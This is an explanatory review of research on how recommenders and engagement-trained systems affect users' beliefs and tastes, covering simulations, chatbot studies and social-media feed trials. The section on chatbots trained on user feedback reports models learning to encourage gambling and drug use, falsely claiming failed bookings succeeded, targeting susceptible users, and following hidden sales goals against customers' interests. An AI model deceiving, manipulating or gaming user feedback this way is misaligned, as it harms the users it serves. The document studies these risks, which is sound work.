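To learn from experience, people also have to keep trying things. In 2005 Jerker Denrell proposed that people stop trying what disappointed them at first, so a bad first impression goes uncorrected even without a recommender. He later developed this account with Gaël Le Mens.

Suppose a new pair of headphones would on average give everyone 0.5 more enjoyment than their current pair, and that luck on a given day has a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of people will enjoy their first day with the new pair less than usual. If they all give up on it, they will go on believing, on average, that it is 0.64 worse, when it is 0.5 better. People who overestimate the new pair after a lucky first day will keep wearing it and correct their estimate.

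A recommender could correct a mistaken dislike by offering the item again later. For example, a music service could replay a song a month after a user rated it badly.

Lee, Li and colleagues tested a related trap in two experiments with 316 people, who had to learn which features predicted rewards and losses. When people saw only the outcomes of their own choices, they often settled on a poor rule. The researchers attribute such traps to people narrowing their attention too early to some of the relevant features.

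However, the experimenters set the rewards, so nobody had a bad first taste of something they would have come to enjoy. Players in Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig's fruit game also couldn't form a mistaken dislike of anything they had tried, because the software told them its exact value. The step from an unlucky first try to a lasting dislike is plausible and follows from simple arithmetic, but these experiments didn't test it on tastes.

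### Do people allow for what they were never shown?

Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner (2025), in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, had people learn about invented, crystal-like aliens. The aliens belonged to eight categories, which differed in six features such as brightness, orientation and curvature. Grey boxes hid the features until the participant clicked on them. Dolan (2025), in *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds*, reports that the team recruited 343 people online and analysed data from 200.

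A control group saw all eight categories equally often and was told to uncover every feature. Active learners chose which categories to study. An algorithm adapted from YouTube's recommender chose the aliens for three personalised groups. For one of these groups, the software also uncovered the features, starting with those the person had looked at most.

The algorithm kept a running estimate of how likely a person was to look at each feature. Every estimate started at one half, and looking at brightness on the first trial, for example, raised the estimate for brightness to two thirds. The algorithm used these estimates to predict how many features the person would uncover on each of 32 aliens. It then chose randomly among the 12 aliens with the highest predictions, giving better odds to those with higher predictions. It repeated this for 128 trials. It was designed to get people to click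 and did not reward accurate learning.

The personalised groups saw a narrower range of categories than the control group and uncovered fewer features. In the two category designs that the main paper reports, 109 of the 120 people in these groups missed at least one of the eight categories entirely. Active learners studied each category almost equally often and spread their clicks fairly evenly over the features. They are the fairer comparison for clicking because the control group was following instructions.

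Afterwards, everyone sorted new aliens into categories. Bahg and colleagues compared each person's answers with the correct ones, using a measure that penalises repeating the same mistake more than making scattered ones. On this measure, the results were about 4 to 30 times as probable if personalisation distorted people's categories as they were if it made no difference. The active learners did about as well as the control group.

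The share of correct answers gave weaker evidence, with a ratio that ranged from 1.4 to 10 and never rose above 2.2 in one of the two designs. So personalisation made people's errors more systematic but had less effect on how often they made them. When participants rated how likely two aliens were to belong to the same category, the personalised groups did not clearly differ from the control group. A third design, in which the categories came in pairs that were hard to tell apart, showed no effect, but the control group also did badly in that design.

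People rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Those in the personalised groups tended to be highly confident when they misclassified aliens from categories they had rarely or never seen. A label they had never seen used would have been a sensible guess for an unfamiliar alien, but they rarely chose one, according to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*. Bahg and colleagues describe their analysis of the confidence trend as exploratory, so it needs repeating.

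*The effects of personalization on category learning*, an earlier summary of the work by Bahg, Day and colleagues, identifies how often a category had appeared as a key variable in explaining overconfidence. If people assume that the features they haven't looked at are like the ones they have, an unfamiliar alien will seem familiar, and they will feel sure about it.

The experiment measured how well people knew categories of aliens, which had correct answers, and didn't ask whether they liked the aliens. It still bears on the theory, which may assume too much of people by treating them as least-squares learners, who could work out from W how little they know about a good they have rarely tried. If people are as unaware of the gaps in their experience with headphones as they were with aliens, they will report firm preferences about models they have barely worn, and asking them how sure they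 are won't reveal the problem.

People who are aware of a system's influence might discount it, but there is some evidence that they also misjudge how strong that influence is. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes experiments in which people worked with several algorithms. A biased algorithm made their judgements more biased by as much as an accurate one made them more accurate, but participants reported that the accurate one had influenced them more.

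### What people fail to learn when they follow a recommender

People may accept these gaps in their self-knowledge because the recommendations are good. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, compare two imaginary kinds of user. Self-exploring users choose for themselves, and recommender-dependent users always take the system's suggestion. Both have fixed tastes, and their enjoyment of a film is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much they value it, plus luck. They can see some features in advance, such as the genre and running time, but discover others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching.

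After each film, both kinds of user update their beliefs about their tastes by Bayes' rule. Self-exploring users choose the next film by drawing a random guess about their tastes from these beliefs and picking the film that looks best under that guess. This method, called Thompson sampling, makes people experiment more when they are unsure. The recommender also uses Thompson sampling, but it starts with the ratings of many other users. It uses these ratings to summarise each film in a small number of factors, which also capture the features that viewers can't see in advance.

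Regret is the enjoyment a user misses by not watching the best film available for them, added up over all the films they watch. For self-exploring users who watch T films, Rafieian and Zuo prove that

regret ≥ gT

The gap g is the average difference between the best film for the user and the best they could identify from the visible features. It remains even if the user knows their own tastes perfectly. For dependent users,

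regret ≤ √(2σ²rHT)

σ² is the variance of luck, r is the number of factors and H is the recommender's initial uncertainty about which film suits the user best. The first expression grows in proportion to T and the second only with its square root, so if g is above zero, following the recommender eventually pays.

How soon a user benefits depends on the values in the formulas. Rafieian and Zuo take σ = 0.5 and r = 40 from earlier work on films. If there are 20 films to choose from and the recommender starts with no information about which is best, H is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. The formulas then guarantee a benefit after 100 films only if g is above 0.77 rating points, but after 400 films a gap of 0.39 is enough. These are worst-case guarantees, and a user could benefit much earlier.

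The proof also makes the generous assumption that the recommender has the same goal as the user. Rafieian and Zuo chose this assumption so that any loss of learning comes from good recommendations and not from a conflict of interest. They expect a system with other goals to do more harm.

To test realistic tastes, the researchers used MovieLens, a public dataset with over a million film ratings from 6,040 people. They picked 400 people who had rated more than 420 films each, and estimated how much each person valued a film's average rating and 50 common tags, such as "great ending". They set aside 20 films per person as a test. The recommender's picks from these 20 soon beat the choices of simulated users who were still learning their tastes, and also beat those of simulated users who knew from the start how much they valued each tag. People with moderately unusual tastes gained most, because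 average ratings already served people with mainstream tastes well, and the recommender had few similar users to learn from when someone's tastes were very unusual.

Dependent users learned less about their own tastes than self-exploring users did. Their estimates moved away from a common starting point more slowly, though this alone would be weak evidence, since a person can change their mind a lot and still be wrong. Rafieian and Zuo therefore also calculated counterfactual regret, which measures how badly a dependent user would choose if the recommender were unavailable for one film. Dependent users watched better films than self-exploring users while the recommender was on, but their regret was consistently higher, meaning they would choose worse films without it.

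Switching the recommender off at random restored most of the learning. When it was unavailable for 30% of films, users who otherwise followed it ended up choosing about as well on their own as the self-explorers did, and their regret stayed close to that of users who always followed it. Some of these schedules beat full self-exploration on both unaided choice and regret. A platform could do this without knowing anything about a person's errors, and users could do it themselves by ignoring the suggestions on some evenings.

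The ratings came from real people, but all of this learning is simulated. Rafieian and Zuo assumed how users learn from the ratings, and their Bayesian user closely resembles the least-squares consumer. The simulation therefore shows what follows if people learn this way, but can't show that they do. Rafieian and Zuo also assumed that people learn nothing from being recommended a film, although a viewer might well take a recommendation as a hint about their own taste. They call for a long randomised field experiment.

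The size of the loss is also uncertain. Each simulated user could watch only films that a real person had rated, often just a few hundred, so self-exploring and dependent users probably watched many of the same films in a different order. A recommender with a much larger catalogue could keep users from seeing whole genres for years, which might make the loss greater. But few people follow every recommendation, so most people may already get some of the benefit of random unavailability.

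### Which assumptions still lack a test on tastes

The assumptions that surprises drive learning and that features compete for credit both have good support when people are trying to predict how good something will be. The claim that people also revise their opinions of absent goods is more doubtful, because the order effect in the baked-goods experiment points to a rule without such revisions. Of these experiments, that one also comes closest to testing tastes, since people ate the products and rated the flavour. But it measured which ingredient they associated with good taste, and the researchers had deliberately made some samples taste better than others.

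A direct test would give two groups the same snacks or songs equally often but in different pairings, then ask people how much they liked each one. Everyone would then need to try each item alone, to check whether the group whose items were paired more consistently had made larger errors in its ratings.

Liking raises a further difficulty that rafts and aliens don't, because the feedback is the person's own enjoyment, which expectations may affect. Someone who is sure that noise cancelling makes headphones comfortable may feel more comfortable wearing them. The surprise would then be smaller than the model assumes, and a mistaken estimate could persist even when the person tries the feature by itself.

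## Why would a system trained for engagement change what users want?

Della Lena and colleagues' model holds tastes fixed, so a provider can only change what people believe about their tastes. Computer scientists who study recommenders have worked more on the possibility that tastes themselves change. Their argument starts from engagement optimisation, which means training or tuning a system to maximise clicks, time spent, return visits or similar behaviour. If some tastes produce more of this behaviour than others, a system can raise its score by shifting people towards those tastes.

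### Why the time horizon matters

Suppose a music service offers a listener ten songs a day. Their taste is broad and hard to predict, so they play five. If the service offered only ambient music for ten days, they would play just three songs a day but would develop a taste for it. After that they would play eight songs a day, because the service has plenty of ambient music. Over T days, leaving their taste alone produces 5T plays, and changing it produces 30 + 8(T − 10), or 8T − 50. Changing it produces more plays once T reaches 17. A system that maximises plays over a week would therefore leave the listener's taste alone, but one that maximises plays over 100 days would change it and gain 250 plays.

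A recommender can change what users want without anyone intending it. Engineers increasingly train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself to repeat those that led to more reward. If listeners who happened to get ambient music early on played more songs in later weeks, the adjustments will make early ambient recommendations more common, even if the software has no concept of taste.

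In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues described this incentive and proposed a way to detect it before a company releases a recommender. They suggest that one taste might produce more engagement than another because the catalogue contains more content for it, or because it is a strong taste, which leads to more clicks than a mild one.

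A system that maximises only the next click can still narrow people's tastes through a feedback loop. It shows them more of what they clicked on, they grow to like it more, and their next clicks reinforce the pattern. But it can only change tastes through steps that each get clicks right away, so it would never take the listener through the ten days of ambient music, when results are poor.

### A test on simulated users

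Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. At each step, the recommender offers a set of items and the user picks one. The user's tastes at step t are a list of numbers, u(t), the item they pick is another list, x(t), and the value they get from it is the product x(t)·u(t). The chance that they pick an item is proportional to its share of the set multiplied by

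e^(β x·u)

The number β measures how consistently people choose what they like. If two items have equal shares and one is worth 1 to the user and the other 0, a user with a β of 1 is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the better one, and a user with a β of 4 about 55 times as likely. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on the user's tastes. They represented tastes as angles, started users near 130°, and made choices most consistent around 80° and 270°. A recommender could therefore get more engagement from users whose tastes moved toward either of those angles.

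The simulation's rule for how tastes change comes from an economic theory by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose their own tastes. Someone who expects to see mostly pop music has a reason to come to like pop, but also wants to keep enjoying what they like now. The simulated users therefore adapt their tastes to what they expect the system to show them.

A company wouldn't know the rule, so Carroll and colleagues tried to recover it from the kind of records a real service keeps, which list what the system offered and what people picked. They simulated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used three quarters of them for training. A neural network estimated the user's current tastes from each history. The researchers then used the formula above to predict the next pick from this estimate, and trained the network until its predictions matched the records. To forecast the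 effect of a new recommender, they let it offer items to the network's simulated user, added the simulated pick to the history, and repeated. The forecasts were almost as good as those of a method that knew the true rule.

A forecast doesn't show whether a change is unwelcome, since people's tastes also change without a recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore wanted a baseline for "natural" shifts, ideally how someone's tastes would develop if they could see and consider everything available. They approximated this with the tastes a person would develop if a recommender picked items at random.

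They then valued each chosen item three times, using the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have had under the random recommender. The first value is ordinary engagement. Adding the other two penalises a recommender for offering items that a person enjoys only because the recommender has changed them. These are the average results for 1,000 simulated histories, with the totals as Carroll and colleagues report them:

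| Recommender | Value by current tastes | Value by original tastes | Value by natural-shift tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-horizon with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by driving users' tastes into one small region. Judged by users' original tastes, the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value. That recommender's total was 35% lower than that of the short-horizon recommender, which moved tastes in the same way but less strongly. The short-horizon total was 40% lower than that of the long-horizon recommender with the penalty.

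The last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and colleagues trained the penalised recommender to maximise the same total that they used to judge it. The loss of engagement is more informative. It was 30%, which they call slight, although it left the penalised recommender below even the short-horizon one. A company that earns money from engagement would have to give up a good deal to adopt the penalty.

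The researchers also trained recommenders entirely on the network's simulated users, as a company might. Under the true rule, the penalised version scored 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The network ranked the two correctly but gave the unpenalised one 7.17, more than twice its true score. A company that relied on such a forecast would underestimate the harm from the unpenalised recommender.

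### What the simulation assumes

The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a system to change simulated users' tastes, but not that this would happen with real people. Carroll and colleagues chose the rule for how tastes change, and they say they set up the experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to manipulate. The system would have had much less to gain if the simulated users hadn't adapted to what they expected to see, or if their choices had been equally consistent whatever their tastes.

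The random recommender isn't a neutral baseline either. If 80% of a music catalogue is pop, random selections will be about 80% pop, and users who adapt to what they expect to see will drift towards pop. Under this method, the drift would count as natural, even though the company chose what to put in the catalogue.

Another difficulty is that the network infers tastes from choices. Someone who stops picking jazz may enjoy it less, or may only have come to expect that they would. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever explains a person's behaviour at that moment. Their method could therefore count a change in someone's estimate of their own taste as a preference shift. It would also count learning as natural, because random selections tend to separate items that a person has only encountered together, which helps them discover what they like.

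In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) divide preferences into passing wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Clicks mostly record passing wants, so a recommender could affect someone's longer-term commitments while leaving their clicks unchanged, or change their clicks without affecting anything they care about. Kanwal and Tran want designers to regulate how AI systems influence the development of preferences, but their framework is theoretical and they don't measure any shifts.

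### Later models of changing tastes

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) divides later research into models that take their rules for how tastes change from existing theory and models that learn those rules from data, as Carroll and colleagues tried to do. Theory-based models can differ greatly on whether a change lasts.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume that people have an innate opinion that they tend to return to. In the simplest version of their model, when a user clicks on a recommendation, their new opinion is a weighted average of their innate opinion, their current opinion and the opinion in the recommended content. If they don't click, the average includes only their innate and current opinions.

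Suppose opinions run from −1 to 1, and a user whose innate opinion is 0 always clicks on content at 1. With weights of 0.3 on the innate opinion, 0.2 on the current one and 0.5 on the content, their opinion settles at 0.625. If they then stop clicking, it falls to 0.25, 0.10 and 0.04 over the next three steps. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that users can limit the drift by clicking less often whenever they notice they have moved too far. However, people return to their old opinions in this model because the equations pull them back, so the result isn't evidence about whether real people would.

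Other researchers have simulated users with language models instead of equations. *SimUSER* (2025) describes 50 agents that scrolled through a film service offering only action and horror. After 5, 20 and 50 pages, the agents rated 500 random films. They tended to give higher ratings to the types of film they had seen most, especially after more than 20 pages. Repetition alone appears to have shifted their preferences, but the experiment needs repeating with people because a language model playing a horror viewer may simply produce the ratings typical of one.

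Simulated users have also become a tool for increasing engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model that learns from large engagement logs to predict how people will respond. Another system then trains on those simulated responses. The model's predictions improved as the history available for each user grew from 10 interactions to 150. Carroll and colleagues proposed learned user models partly as a safety check, but the same kind of model can help a system find whatever raises engagement, including changes in users' tastes.

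### Chatbots trained on user feedback

The same incentive applies to chatbots trained on their users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, then trained the chatbot on both.

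In one scenario, people asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, and some rewarded it for encouraging the habit. In another, people asked a booking assistant for tickets, but its booking tool always failed. Williams and colleagues call users "gameable" if harmful replies can win positive feedback from them. When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapist encouraged gambling, drug use and theft, and the booking assistant falsely told people their bookings had gone through.

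The therapy chatbot also learned to single out susceptible, or "gameable", users. When they made up only 2% of users, it learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the others appropriate advice. At first, a background note described gameable users as gullible or overdependent. But the chatbot learned to target them even faster when the only difference between the groups was that one liked red and the other blue. When all users had identical opening messages, it had to identify gameable users from the conversation itself, and it gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with them and 20% of conversations with the rest.

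Standard safety measures didn't reliably help. The harmful chatbots often scored about the same as the original on tests for flattery and offensive language. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination.

These results support the claim that training on feedback can produce targeted influence, but they provide little evidence about preference shifts. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training over as many as ten was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The researchers chose the term "feedback gaming" because the chatbot exploited flaws in how users gave ratings rather than changing users more deeply or lastingly. In the terms used here, the chatbot obtained a better report without necessarily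 changing anyone's taste or estimate.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta AI. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, but people who give more hearts on their first day are more likely to still be using Meta AI in the second week. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the chatbot's reward, alongside helpfulness and safety.

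In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, giving hearts a small weight in training raised their frequency by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Heavy training on hearts could also make it repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to end a conversation. People may have liked the warmer replies, but the farewells show that a chatbot can also get hearts by creating occasions for people to give them. Han and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's preferences changed.

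### How distant rewards reach a chatbot

In the music example, the system gains from later engagement, and it may be hard to train a chatbot on such a delayed outcome. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, studied this problem with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by their company, Slingshot AI. They trained a model to predict how users would behave after each possible reply, including whether they would return on later days. They then simulated conversations in which the chatbot always gave whichever of four candidate replies scored highest on some mixture of these predictions.

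Choosing replies by the predicted chance that the user would return raised predicted retention by only 0.78 percentage points, because a single reply had little effect on whether someone would come back days later. Rewarding a mixture of 26 signals, such as insight, appreciation and agreement, raised it by 1.54 points, but rewarding only the user's agreement with the chatbot raised it by 1.47. Simulated users then agreed more often, wrote shorter messages and spoke less about distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as people disclosing less, not as improved wellbeing.

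A distant reward may be too weak to train on directly, but a developer can replace it with a more immediate one, which can create a different incentive. Rewarding a chatbot for agreement encourages it to say what the user already thinks, or to persuade the user to agree with it. Zhu and colleagues rejected the agreement-only version and released one based on the mixture. In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, it raised the share of people who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points. Users also expressed more agreement, insight and positive feelings. The company has an interest in these results, and they don't show whether the chatbot changed what users wanted from it.

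Training over longer conversations has also become more practical since Williams and colleagues had difficulty with it. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated users that produce private thoughts and a rating after every turn. Using these ratings as a reward for training over several turns worked as well as using a separate judge and took less than half the computing power.

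Studies of real conversations suggest what an engagement reward might favour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that when either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. The romantic messages may not have caused the extra length, since people who are already attached to a chatbot are likely both to talk longer and to express that attachment. But rewarding length would reinforce romantic replies whatever the cause of the correlation, as long as it held during training.

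So far there is little sign that what people ask chatbots for has changed much. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) follows people over time in logs from Bing Copilot and from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The subjects they raised usually changed little, and the changes rarely matched across the two sources. Bing Copilot users narrowed their range of uses, while less active WildChat users broadened theirs. People's requests don't reveal everything about their tastes, but these logs don't support the idea that chatbots in general are already narrowing what people want.

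### Targeting without training

A chatbot can also target susceptible people because a business has told it what to sell. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 language models the role of a company's customer assistant in 540 everyday scenarios with two options each. They recorded which option each model recommended without a goal, then gave it a hidden instruction to get the customer to take the other one. In one case, an airline customer short of money had to choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund in all 20 trials without a goal, but when given the hidden instruction, it used the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

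Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. Among the nine whose weights are public, the share of replies that did so rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The instruction raised the share of replies that used the customer's situation to persuade them by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said they were short of money than for those who said they weren't. The difference was 6.7 points between customers who said they were anxious and those who said the opposite. The increase was slightly smaller for customers who said they knew little about the subject than for those who said they knew a lot. One model, GPT-6.1-sol, promoted the goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so assistants don't have to behave this way.

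The customers in this study were scripted, so it measures what assistants say, not how that affects people. But it does show that an assistant could target users even if it wasn't trained for engagement.

### When a platform knows more than its users

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) analyses a platform that profits from knowing how people will respond to its products. As in the theory of Della Lena and colleagues, only people's beliefs change. Each product is either good or bad, and buyers learn which by using it. They normally discover a bad product's faults eventually, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive design or a delayed cost hides their faults for a while.

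In the first version of the model, neither the platform nor the user knows which products are glossy. In the second, the platform can tell from the behaviour of similar customers. The user doesn't realise that the platform knows, so draws no conclusions from what it offers or charges.

Suppose half of all headphones are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and the gloss never wears off. As months pass without a problem, someone who buys a glossy pair and reasons correctly from their experience will raise their estimate of the chance that the pair is good from 50% towards 67%. The platform knows the pair is bad, because only bad products are glossy in this model. It can keep selling the pair at a price that reflects the buyer's growing confidence.

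This kind of knowledge helps the platform guide people to good products, but it also helps it find bad ones that will keep them happy for now. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that users gain on average if gloss wears off quickly enough and lose if it lasts long enough. The platform profits in both cases. When gloss lasts, a larger range of products makes users worse off because the platform has more glossy ones to choose from.

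In the theory of Della Lena and colleagues, a provider has to know each person's errors to exploit them, and this model explains how it could. Unlike luck, gloss misleads similar people in the same direction, so the platform can learn about one person's mistake from everyone else's. But the conclusion depends on users never becoming suspicious, since someone who wondered why the platform was recommending a particular pair so heavily would be harder to exploit.

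### Telling a changed taste from a mistaken estimate

The learning account of Della Lena and colleagues and the preference-shift account of Carroll and colleagues can predict the same survey answers and the same clicks. They differ in other ways:

| | Learning account | Preference-shift account |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The person's estimate of a fixed taste | The taste itself |
| What the system must know | The person's past exposure, to slow their learning; their errors, to push estimates in a chosen direction | Which recommendations led to more engagement later |
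| Does the change reverse once exposure is varied? | Yes, after the person has tried the items separately often enough | Only if the taste adapts again or drifts back |
| What data would tell them apart | People with different past exposure expect to enjoy an item differently, but on average enjoy it equally | People with different past exposure enjoy the same item differently |

The preference-shift account requires less of the system, because a long-horizon recommender only needs enough data to connect early recommendations with later clicks. But it also requires users' tastes to respond to exposure, which Carroll and colleagues had to assume.

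Reversal alone is weak evidence for either account. If a listener returns to jazz after a month of varied music, they may have corrected a mistake or their taste may have drifted back. A month without music from the service would be more informative. In the learning account, people revise their estimates only after new experiences, so the listener's opinion of jazz should stay the same during the break, apart from any forgetting. In a model like Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's, it should move back towards its starting point.

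Engagement logs can't show whether a system changed users' tastes or only their estimates of what they would enjoy, because the logs record that someone skipped a song but not whether they would have liked it. A music service could find out by randomly assigning listeners to different playlists for some months, then asking everyone to rate the same unfamiliar songs before and after hearing them. If the groups' ratings differed only before listening, that would point to mistaken estimates, while a difference that remained after listening would point to a change in taste. For products with superficial appeal, the second rating would have to come much later, because the platform may be exploiting users' first impressions.

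## What have experiments on real feeds and recommenders found?

The randomised trials most similar to the playlist experiment are about politics. Researchers change what people see on social media for days or months, then ask what they think of parties, politicians and issues. These reported preferences are harder to interpret than song ratings, because people can't check whether they dislike the other party the way they can play a song to find out whether they enjoy it. So the trials can show that a feed changed what people say, but not whether it changed their tastes or only their estimates of those tastes.

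### Taking the algorithm away

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) compared Facebook and Instagram users who kept their usual feed, ranked by an algorithm, with users they switched to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. According to Princeton SPIA (2023), 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part from October to December 2020, around the US presidential election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms but could not censor the findings.

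CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* reports that the new feed increased content from untrustworthy sources by 68.8% on Facebook and 22.1% on Instagram. Uncivil posts fell by 43% on Facebook but not on Instagram. The researchers found no significant change over the three months in how far apart people were on the issues, how they felt about the two parties, or how much they knew about politics.

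The change in exposure was smaller than the percentages suggest, because untrustworthy sources made up only 2.6% of the average Facebook feed and uncivil posts 3.2%. In every hundred posts, people on the chronological feed saw about two more from untrustworthy sources and one or two fewer uncivil ones.

They also used the platforms less. *New research on social media during the 2020 election, and my predictions* suggests that this decline reinforced itself, because people who log in less also post less, get fewer likes and have less reason to come back. The trial therefore changed the order of posts and also reduced the time people spent reading them. The commentary also notes that the researchers weighted their estimates to represent a broader population of US users, which makes the results less precise than you would expect from the number of participants.

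A trial that left the algorithm on but changed its sources had a similar result. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes this trial, which involved 23,377 Facebook users during the same election. The researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, and people saw more content from the other side and less uncivil language. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including feelings about the parties, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Because the estimates were precise, this is good evidence against a large effect.

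### Switching an algorithm on and off

Both trials began with people who already had an algorithmic feed. If the algorithm had influenced their opinions, removing it might not reverse the influence. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off, because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed.

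The researchers recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed and the rest the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about 85% said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

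The table compares people who switched feeds with people who didn't. The numbers are percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 (0.7 to 9.7) | −1.6 |
| Shares Republican policy priorities, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) | +0.9 |
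| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) | −1.0 |
| Does not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) | −0.8 |
| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) | +0.2 |

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policies and current events and found that switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. Switching it off moved opinions by only 0.02, with an interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a full reversal of −0.12. The switching-off comparison had about three times as many participants, so a small sample doesn't explain the smaller effect.

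Neither switch significantly affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation (how much more warmly they feel about their own party than about the other).

With the algorithm on, users saw what one company's system happened to promote in 2023. Compared with the chronological feed, it was 19.9% more likely to show a conservative post and 3.1% more likely to show a liberal one. It also showed 27.4% more posts from political activists and 58.1% fewer from news organisations. The change in opinions appears to have come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly moved. An algorithm that promoted different posts might have had a different effect or none.

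### Do followed accounts explain the difference?

Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm's effects last partly because it changes which accounts people follow. They checked which accounts 2,387 of the participants followed at the end of the study. People who had switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists. On a chronological feed, these people would have seen 60% more posts by conservative accounts than people who had never switched. Someone who turned the algorithm off again would therefore still see many posts from accounts it had introduced them to.

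This also fits an experiment that Gauthier and colleagues cite, in which people deactivated Facebook in 2018, lost access to the accounts they followed, and became less polarised.

But the trial doesn't establish this explanation. The researchers didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for anyone, so the claim that its effects persist depends on comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds beforehand. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, used X more often and were more likely to have a college education. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the researchers acknowledge that the groups may have differed in unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control. And because they collected the lists of followed accounts only at the end, they can't tell whether people followed activists before or after changing their minds.

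Nor can the trial show whether people's values changed or subjects such as immigration simply came to mind more easily in the survey.

If the explanation is right, though, a chronological feed is a poor stand-in for a feed without algorithmic influence. It sorts posts only by time, but the posts come from accounts people follow, some of which an earlier algorithm may have suggested. It also gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

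These findings bear on Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things like a person's interests. A chronological feed is an obvious candidate. The Meta and X trials come close to testing such an option, although they took place in the US and the researchers decided who used it. They suggest that when people turn profiling off after using a platform for some time, their opinions won't change much in the first few months. The option may matter more to new users, who haven't yet chosen whom to follow. Neither trial tested this possibility, or feeds that avoid profiling by showing everyone the same popular posts.

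### Moving hostile posts up and down

Researchers can also keep a feed's algorithm and remove only one kind of post. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues published a trial of this on X in *Science* in 2025, having first described it in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their browser extension rearranged people's feeds as they loaded, without the company's help. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other side. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile.

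The 1,256 participants were US Democrats and Republicans who saw at least some political content on X. For the first three days, the extension changed nothing. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people, which cut their exposure by 91.2% compared with a control group. In a parallel experiment, it inserted hostile posts that matched the person's own politics, which raised their exposure by 23.1%.

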